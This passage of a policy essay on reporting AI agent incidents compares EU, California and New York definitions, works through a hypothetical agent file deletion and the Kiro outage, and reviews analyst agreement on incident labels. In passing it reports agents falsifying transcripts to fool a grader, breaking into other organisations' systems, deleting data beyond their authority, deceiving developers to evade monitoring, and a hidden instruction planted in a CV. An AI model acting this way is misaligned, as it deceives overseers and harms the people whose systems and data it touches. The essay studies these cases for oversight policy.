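| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office supervises; otherwise national law decides | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
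| In force? | Since August 2026, with little effect before December 2027 | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must meet the same legal duty another way. The Code defines "without undue delay" and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting limit, to the AI Act's list of harms. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

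The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires a provider to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold these responsibilities need enough staff, money, information and computing power to carry them out. A company that had done this properly could identify who owned the risk when its staff restarted a dangerous test.

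California's law is much narrower. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a person is injured or killed as a result;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
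- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind can occur without any harm, and it fits agents best. OpenAI's agents came fairly close to it when they falsified transcripts, though it is debatable whether fooling a grader subverts a "control".

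#### What has happened in practice

The EU's threshold for reporting serious incidents is already proving hard to apply. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody had died, no infrastructure had failed, and filling a dormant wiki with agents' chatter hardly counts as serious harm to property. The Commission did not say which provision the report came under. Yet OpenAI filed no formal report when another incident at the company, known as RubyGems, came to light, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

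In October the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had got into other organisations' systems. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

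Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report that incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

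### How the definitions differ

The experts in London identified inconsistent definitions as a central problem. The Future Society describes three disagreements behind it: whether to count only proven harm or also near misses; whether to include deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended; and whether an incident must be a single event or can be a gradual effect such as widespread job losses. These are points that gathered support in a discussion, not a consensus or the result of a study. But the texts bear the experts out:

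| Source | "Incident" | "Serious incident" or equivalent | "Hazard" or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (not binding) | An event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm | The same, with serious harm | A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident |
| AI Incident Database (voluntary) | An "alleged harm or near-harm event" | No separate category | Counts as an incident |
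| EU AI Act | No separate definition | One of the four harms listed above | Not mentioned |
| EU Code of Practice | No separate definition | The Act's harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers must take near misses into account, but need not report them |
| SB 53 | No separate definition | "Critical safety incident", usually with injury or catastrophe | Only deception of the developer |
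| RAISE Act | No separate definition | Largely follows California | Largely follows California |

The Future Society's comparison confuses two of California's terms. It lists help with weapons of mass destruction and autonomous crime among critical safety incidents, but the statute puts these in its definition of catastrophic risk, which has its own very high threshold of damage. If specialists writing about definitions can confuse the two terms, a company's on-call staff probably will too.

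### One deletion under every rule

Suppose that in January 2028 a recruitment firm in Dublin starts using a newly released agent to filter job applications for employers. The agent logs in with a valid credential that the firm gave it for this work. While removing duplicates, it deletes all the files of one customer, a hotel chain, including applications from 2,000 people. Staff restore everything from a backup the next day, and nobody loses a job offer. One company trained the model, and a smaller one built the agent. The agent is high-risk because it filters job applications, so the EU's rules are likely to apply.

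| Rule | Who must report | To whom, and when | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Perhaps the agent's provider; the recruitment firm must alert it at once | Irish authority, within 15 days | Whether files are "property", and whether losing them for a day is "serious" harm |
| Article 55 and the Code | Perhaps the model's developer, if it ever finds out | AI Office, within 15 days, or 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The same words, and whether misusing a valid login is a "breach" |
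| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody | – | Nothing; there was no injury, catastrophe or deception |
| OECD definitions | Nobody, since they impose no duties | – | Whether a day without files is "harm" (an incident) or a narrow escape (a hazard) |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Whichever of the firm and the hotel chain controls the data | Irish data protection regulator, within 72 hours | Whether any risk to the applicants is "unlikely" |

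The deletion might also be reportable under Article 73 through the clause on fundamental rights. The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and the GDPR requires businesses to keep such data secure. If the deletion happened because the firm's security was inadequate, the firm has arguably infringed a duty that protects a fundamental right. Unlike the other clauses, this one does not include the word "serious". Read literally, it would make almost any data breach involving a high-risk system a serious incident. The drafters can hardly have intended this, but a cautious provider might well follow the text and report.

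The GDPR applies most directly to this event, although it was not written with agents in mind. It counts the accidental loss of personal data as a breach, even if the loss is temporary. The firm must record the breach in any case, and must notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put the applicants at risk. The agent's maker may also have to report the event. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents affecting the security of digital products, under the law described in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. It is again a matter of interpretation whether an agent's own mistake, with no attacker involved, affects a product's "security".

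If the backup had failed and the files had been permanently lost, the harm to property would look much more serious and would probably lead to a report under Article 73, even though the agent's actions and permissions would have been the same. If the customer had been an electricity company and the deletion had cut off supply, the two-day limit would apply only if the disruption was "irreversible", and it is unclear whether a week-long outage would meet that test.

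The EU's threshold therefore depends mostly on the outcome, and only incidentally on how the agent behaved. This suits a rule meant to alert authorities to people in danger, but it is less suited to detecting agents that exceed their authority, because the regulator would not learn of the failure at the recruitment firm, which had a backup. None of the definitions covers who or what judged the deletion, or whether the credential's owner meant to permit it.

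### What an incident form should ask

If an event is reported, the form determines what the regulator learns. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what a report about a compromised agent should contain. The paper notes that the AI Act's logging rules specify no fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short, because an attacker can plant false memories in an agent gradually and long before anyone notices.

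Much of their list concerns the gap between what an agent could do and what it did:

- **Tools:** which ones were available, and which the agent actually used, with the details it filled in and the responses it received.
- **Autonomy:** how much the design allowed, and how much the agent exercised at the time.
- **Identity:** whether it acted under its own account or a user's.
- **Delegation:** the full chain from the person or agent that started the task.
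- **Other agents:** which ones it was meant to work with, which ones took part, and what they sent each other.

They also ask for the agent's messages, its written reasoning, the source of any outside data, and everything it read or changed in memory.

In the Dublin case, these answers would help distinguish three explanations that would look the same to an outside observer. A member of staff might have told the agent to delete the hotel chain's files, an applicant might have hidden an instruction in a CV, or the agent might have guessed that the files were duplicates. The delegation chain would help identify the first, the data sources the second, and the reasoning perhaps the third. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and a different person should be held accountable.

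I would add an entry for who or what approved the action, with what authority, and what the approver saw. The list covers autonomy and delegation but has no separate entry for approvals, so a human approval and a standing permission could look alike.

The paper covers attacks on agents, but suggests that its description of the agent could also be used for accidents and for incidents that agents cause. It calls the scheme preliminary. The compulsory fields have not been decided, and the form has not been tried on a real case. The paper also warns that a detailed report can leak trade secrets or personal data, that an attacker might stage an incident to force a disclosure, and that a compromised agent might tamper with the logs.

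To protect privacy, Pustozerova and colleagues favour fixed categories over free text. This would make reports easier to count, but investigators would lose details nobody had anticipated. For example, a form designed before April 2026 would probably have had no category for backups stored on the same volume as the data they backed up.

### The case for broad terms and fewer reports

Vague definitions have advantages. Legislators writing the AI Act in 2024 could not have described a 2026 coding agent, and a statute that listed "tool calls" and "harnesses" would soon be out of date. Companies could also redesign their products to fall outside its wording. Because the Act refers to systems, outputs and harm, the Commission could apply it to agents without a new law. A court or regulator can also narrow a broad term when a case arises, but can rarely extend a term to cover something it excludes.

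The objection to wider reporting is that important reports get lost among too many others. A few months after the GDPR's 72-hour rule began in 2018, the UK's data protection regulator was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line. Roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to the regulator's staff, that they had nothing to report.

Agents could produce far more reports. Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls contained about 8,000 that looked irreversible. If one in a hundred of those was a mistake, that sample alone would generate 80 reports, mostly about things like an email sent to the wrong customer. The Future Society records a related worry that companies under a purely mandatory system will file poor reports to satisfy the rule and learn nothing from them.

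Both points are good reasons not to set a low threshold for compulsory reports, but they aren't reasons to leave the wording unclear. The law can keep a broad definition of an AI system and still specify whether data is property and how long a disruption must last to be irreversible. The Commission could do this in its final guidance on Article 73 without changing the Act.

The Future Society recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that European aviation already combines the two, and protects people who report by removing their names and not punishing honest mistakes. The Code of Practice has a partial equivalent for AI. Hennis finds three places where it requires developers to take near misses into account, but it covers only the makers of the most powerful models. PocketOS and the marketplace, whose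 agents are not high-risk, have no comparable duty to learn from near misses.

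## Can different analysts apply the same terms and reach the same finding?

A question about approvals on an incident form is useful only if different people would answer it the same way. Researchers test this by having two or more analysts label the same incidents separately and comparing the labels. If one analyst writes that the harness judged the lamp refund and another writes that nobody did, a national count of "incidents without a judgment" will partly depend on who read which report.

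A vocabulary can pass the test and still be incorrect, because two analysts can make the same mistake, such as believing an agent's "confession". But a label that analysts apply inconsistently is a poor basis for a finding against anyone.

### Measuring agreement

Analysts would sometimes agree by luck, so the share of cases on which they agree overstates how well they are doing. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, called kappa (κ):

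κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, read 100 invented incidents and record for each one whether a judgment preceded the harmful action.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Ana: no | 5 | 35 | 40 |
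| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 incidents, so observed agreement is 0.80. Ana answers "yes" 60% of the time and Ben 50%. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say "yes" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of cases and "no" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect, though these bands are only a convention.

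The table is more informative than the score because it shows which analyst saw a judgment when they disagreed. Only Ana saw one in 15 cases, and only Ben did in 5. Ana may be counting a standing permission as a judgment even when nothing checked the action against it. If so, one written rule could settle most of their disagreements.

Kappa also falls when one answer is very common. If Ana and Ben each said "yes" 90 times and agreed on 80 incidents, all of them "yes", chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be −0.11. One answer could easily be this common with agents, because most of their actions pass some automatic check. For larger groups of analysts, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which they interpret in much the same way.

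### Agreement about AI incidents

Much of this research relies on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that held 1,449 incidents in April 2026. A typical entry, such as *Incident 1604* (2026) on the Hugging Face break-in, lists the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties.

Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, sorted 177 of the database's incidents into four tiers of oversight. An agent may act alone in the first tier, must notify someone in the second, needs a person's approval in the third, and should not act on its own at all in the fourth. Three annotators had already labelled many of the incidents for autonomy and harm, which made it possible to calculate kappa for each pair:

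| Annotators | Autonomy | Harm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.44 (75 incidents) | 0.58 (83) | 0.58 (72) |
| 1 and 3 | 0.78 (60) | 0.74 (66) | 0.77 (53) |
| 2 and 3 | 0.50 (9) | 0.82 (11) | 0.75 (8) |

The respectable-looking tier scores mostly measure agreement about harm and show little of the disagreement about autonomy. The annotators did not assign tiers themselves. Each tier was derived from their harm and autonomy labels using Bahidika's rubric, which puts every severe harm in the top tier and every negligible one in the bottom tier, whatever the agent's autonomy. Of the 177 incidents, 160 involved severe or negligible harm.

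The paper also applies its own rubric inconsistently, first counting all 41 severe incidents in the top tier and later treating 15 of them as second-tier. The pilot left out another 37 incidents because a label was unclear or missing, but an investigator assigned one of those incidents would still have to classify it. Bahidika calls the work exploratory and asks for a test in which several researchers classify the same sample.

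Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report much better agreement in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They coded 695 incidents for 12 kinds of failure between people and AI systems, such as the system exceeding its task or the user having no time to intervene. Two coders compared their labels on 139 incidents. Kappa was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the 12 kinds of failure and 0.95 for autonomy.

The two coders had helped to write the definitions and had revised them more than 16 times, so they probably shared an understanding that the written rules do not fully convey. Autonomy was also easier to label because it had only two values, low and high. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, "high" covers both an agent whose user approved its plan beforehand and one whose user saw only a summary afterwards. Merging categories can often raise agreement, but here it removes the distinction that someone investigating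 an approval most needs.

Agreement can appear even higher in small tests. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), two people agreed perfectly on 20 incidents, but one of them had created the categories. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 on 31 incidents, with a margin of error from 0.75 to 1.00. An average can also hide poor agreement on a single category. Two annotators in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reached 0.76 across 32 types of response to AI incidents, but only 0.17 for protections against conflicts of interest.

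People seem to agree more readily on what happened than on why. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for the type of failure. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) similarly found that failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts a report, were easier to settle than failures of an agent's thinking.

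Disagreement is greater still when analysts have to decide which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Kim and colleagues had three experts mark every such step in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16% were marked by all three and 56% by only one. The researchers deliberately gave no guidance on what a good approach would have been, so one expert might expect an agent to search the web first while another accepted starting with code. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators had to name one agent and one step per log, and alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

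### Aviation's experience with HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, from which Ezell and colleagues borrowed, has been tested far more. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann designed it with 19 categories of cause at four levels, from unsafe acts up to the organisation.

Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, had 125 safety professionals classify 95 causes of real accidents after a two-day course. Cohen (2017), in *A Human Factors Approach for Identifying Latent Failures in Healthcare Settings*, gives the detailed results. Agreement between analysts, measured by alpha, was 0.79 for the four levels but 0.67 for the 19 categories. Among individual categories, it was 0.82 for "physical environment" and 0.46 for "decision error".

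People disagreed about how to label one statement, which described an electrical operator who "got distracted by an external noise" and forgot to take some readings. Most chose "skill-based error", but others chose the physical environment, because of the noise, or the operator's mental state, because of the distraction. All three answers are reasonable because the statement describes a chain of causes, but the exercise allowed only one label.

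These conditions were favourable, because the system's developers ran the course and the researchers had chosen statements for their clarity. A real investigator has to find the causes before classifying them. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011) tested the system in a small military air traffic control organisation, where people trained themselves from a workbook. According to Cohen, the controllers agreed on about 36% of classifications and human factors specialists on about 35%.

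Researchers disagree about how reliably analysts apply the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most had found acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that five of the six studies designed to test reliability had found the system unreliable. Three of those five used a military version with nearly 150 extra subcategories. These three studies' overall scores looked acceptable mainly because coders agreed on which subcategories obviously did not apply. The Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the military version was unreliable.

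Shappell replied that the extra subcategories are not part of HFACS. That is a fair defence of the original system, but the review had counted those three studies in favour of HFACS. He and Wiegmann co-wrote the review and the 2016 test, so the strongest evidence for HFACS comes partly from the people who designed it.

### The test that is missing

No published study appears to have tested whether analysts can apply "proposal", "judgment" and "execution" consistently, either as defined earlier or in the rival versions from Liu, from Kaul and colleagues, and in the Internet-Drafts. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who measured agreement on related matters such as whether an agent exceeded its task.

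Results for other schemes suggest that analysts in a test would agree most about execution, since a payment or deletion usually leaves a record. They should mostly agree about proposals if they have the agent's log. They will probably agree least about judgment, because it depends on who had authority and on what a piece of software checked. Agreement on all three terms may still be higher than agreement on which step was decisive, because the terms concern what happened and not what an agent should have done.

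In a fair test, analysts who did not help write the definitions would apply them to incidents that someone else had chosen, including awkward ones, such as an incident in which a supervisor had approved a plan as a whole. The analysts would work from full logs and agree beforehand where the harness ends. The researchers would report kappa separately for each term.

They would also need to allow the answer "unknown" for cases like the PocketOS deletion, where it is unclear whether Cursor's harness judged the command. The public databases are unsuitable for such a test. Wang and colleagues point out that neither of the two they used records whether a checkpoint existed.

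### Was the Kiro outage "user error"?

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), failed in mainland China. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire's account of a Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter. These people said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

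Amazon confirmed a disruption to Cost Explorer, a tool that helps customers track their spending, but blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It wrote that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. In its statement, Amazon did not deny that Kiro made the changes. The two sides also disagree about a second incident, which an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire happened elsewhere in Amazon.

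Others have classified the December outage differently. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry that does not represent the organisation's official view, calls it a malfunction of an AI system. Wang and colleagues code it as an overextension of delegated authority, because Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access. Each label points to a different remedy:

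| Source | Label | What it suggests fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | User error | How staff set up access |
| OECD | AI malfunction | The agent |
| Wang and colleagues | Overextended authority | The practice of letting agents inherit a person's access |

In the terms defined earlier, Kiro's plan to delete the environment was a proposal and the deletion was an execution. Whether there was a judgment is less clear. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro's access let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes, but Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards. If the sign-off already applied, a required judgment never took place. If it did not, the only judgment may have been the access system's permission check, which allowed the deletion because someone had given the role too much access. The public accounts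 do not settle which is true, so analysts could disagree about whether there was a judgment even if they shared a perfect definition of the term.

"User error" may well be accurate, but it does not imply "not AI". Someone set the access too wide, and the agent's choice to delete was also one of the causes. As Amazon argues, a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but an investigator would ask that person why they chose deletion over a smaller repair. Calling the outage user error makes it easier to avoid asking the same question about Kiro. Amazon also has a commercial reason to prefer that label, because it sells AI agents to its cloud customers.

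Labels can also change before outsiders see them. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document about a "trend of incidents" originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. According to CNBC, the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the document. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

### Common categories and formal standards

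Aviation authorities once had a similar problem, because their databases described the same kinds of accident in different terms. Around the turn of the century, ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US partnership of government and industry, formed a group to write shared occurrence categories. Its members came from regulators, accident investigation boards, airlines and manufacturers.

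The categories come with notes on borderline cases. A plane that hits a hillside while under the crew's control belongs under "controlled flight into terrain", but if the crew had already lost control, the category is "loss of control in flight". Analysts can assign several categories to one event, so an engine failure that leads to a loss of control counts as both. Allowing several categories would have removed much of the disagreement about the distracted electrician. The categories also describe events without assigning blame, which makes it easier for airlines and regulators to agree on them.

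AI incident databases do not yet apply terms consistently enough for different analysts to reach the same finding. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) points out that the AIAAIC repository lists smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre as an AI incident, and proposes a common format for entries. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular audits to find misclassified incidents. The databases also collect different events. When Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC entries and 16 from the AI Incident Database with "agent" in the title, only six incidents appeared in both.

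Formal standards cover some related questions. ISO/IEC 22989, an AI vocabulary published in 2022 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. This definition is broad enough to include some very simple devices, and it does not separate choosing an action from permitting it. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, began an initiative on AI agents that focuses on security, identity and the ability of different agents to work together. Such standards could make it easier to trace who gave an agent its access, but an investigator would still have to decide whether anyone judged a particular action.

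### Objections to shared terms

People can apply shared terms as a box-ticking exercise. If a form has a yes/no box for whether a judgment occurred, a business can tick "yes" for a supervisor who approved 300 refunds in an hour. A high kappa would then show only that people tick the box consistently. The fuller entry on approvals suggested earlier would make such box-ticking harder, especially if it also recorded how much time the approver had. It would also help people who disagree about the definition of judgment, since a reader who thinks only people can judge could use the same data and leave out approvals by software.

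Lawyers and engineers will also probably keep using some terms differently. To a lawyer, a judgment is usually a court's ruling, and executing a contract often means signing it. This is workable as long as nobody mistakes one meaning for the other. An investigator can record that the harness approved a payment under a £100 limit, and a court can decide separately whether setting that limit was careless. A finding that no judgment occurred does not mean that someone was negligent, since a business may reasonably let an agent do harmless things unchecked.

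The objection that early standards favour their authors is harder to answer. A company that sells signed receipts for agents' actions would benefit from a rule that only a signed approval counts as a judgment. Even authors with nothing to sell tend to test their own schemes under favourable conditions, as the history of HFACS suggests. One safeguard is to test the definitions on incidents like the PocketOS deletion, where nobody was using the authors' products. Another is to have outsiders code the incidents and publish their disagreements.

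Waiting for a perfect vocabulary also has a drawback, because companies choose their own labels in the meantime, as Amazon did. A standards body could publish provisional terms with their test results and withdraw any that analysts cannot apply consistently.
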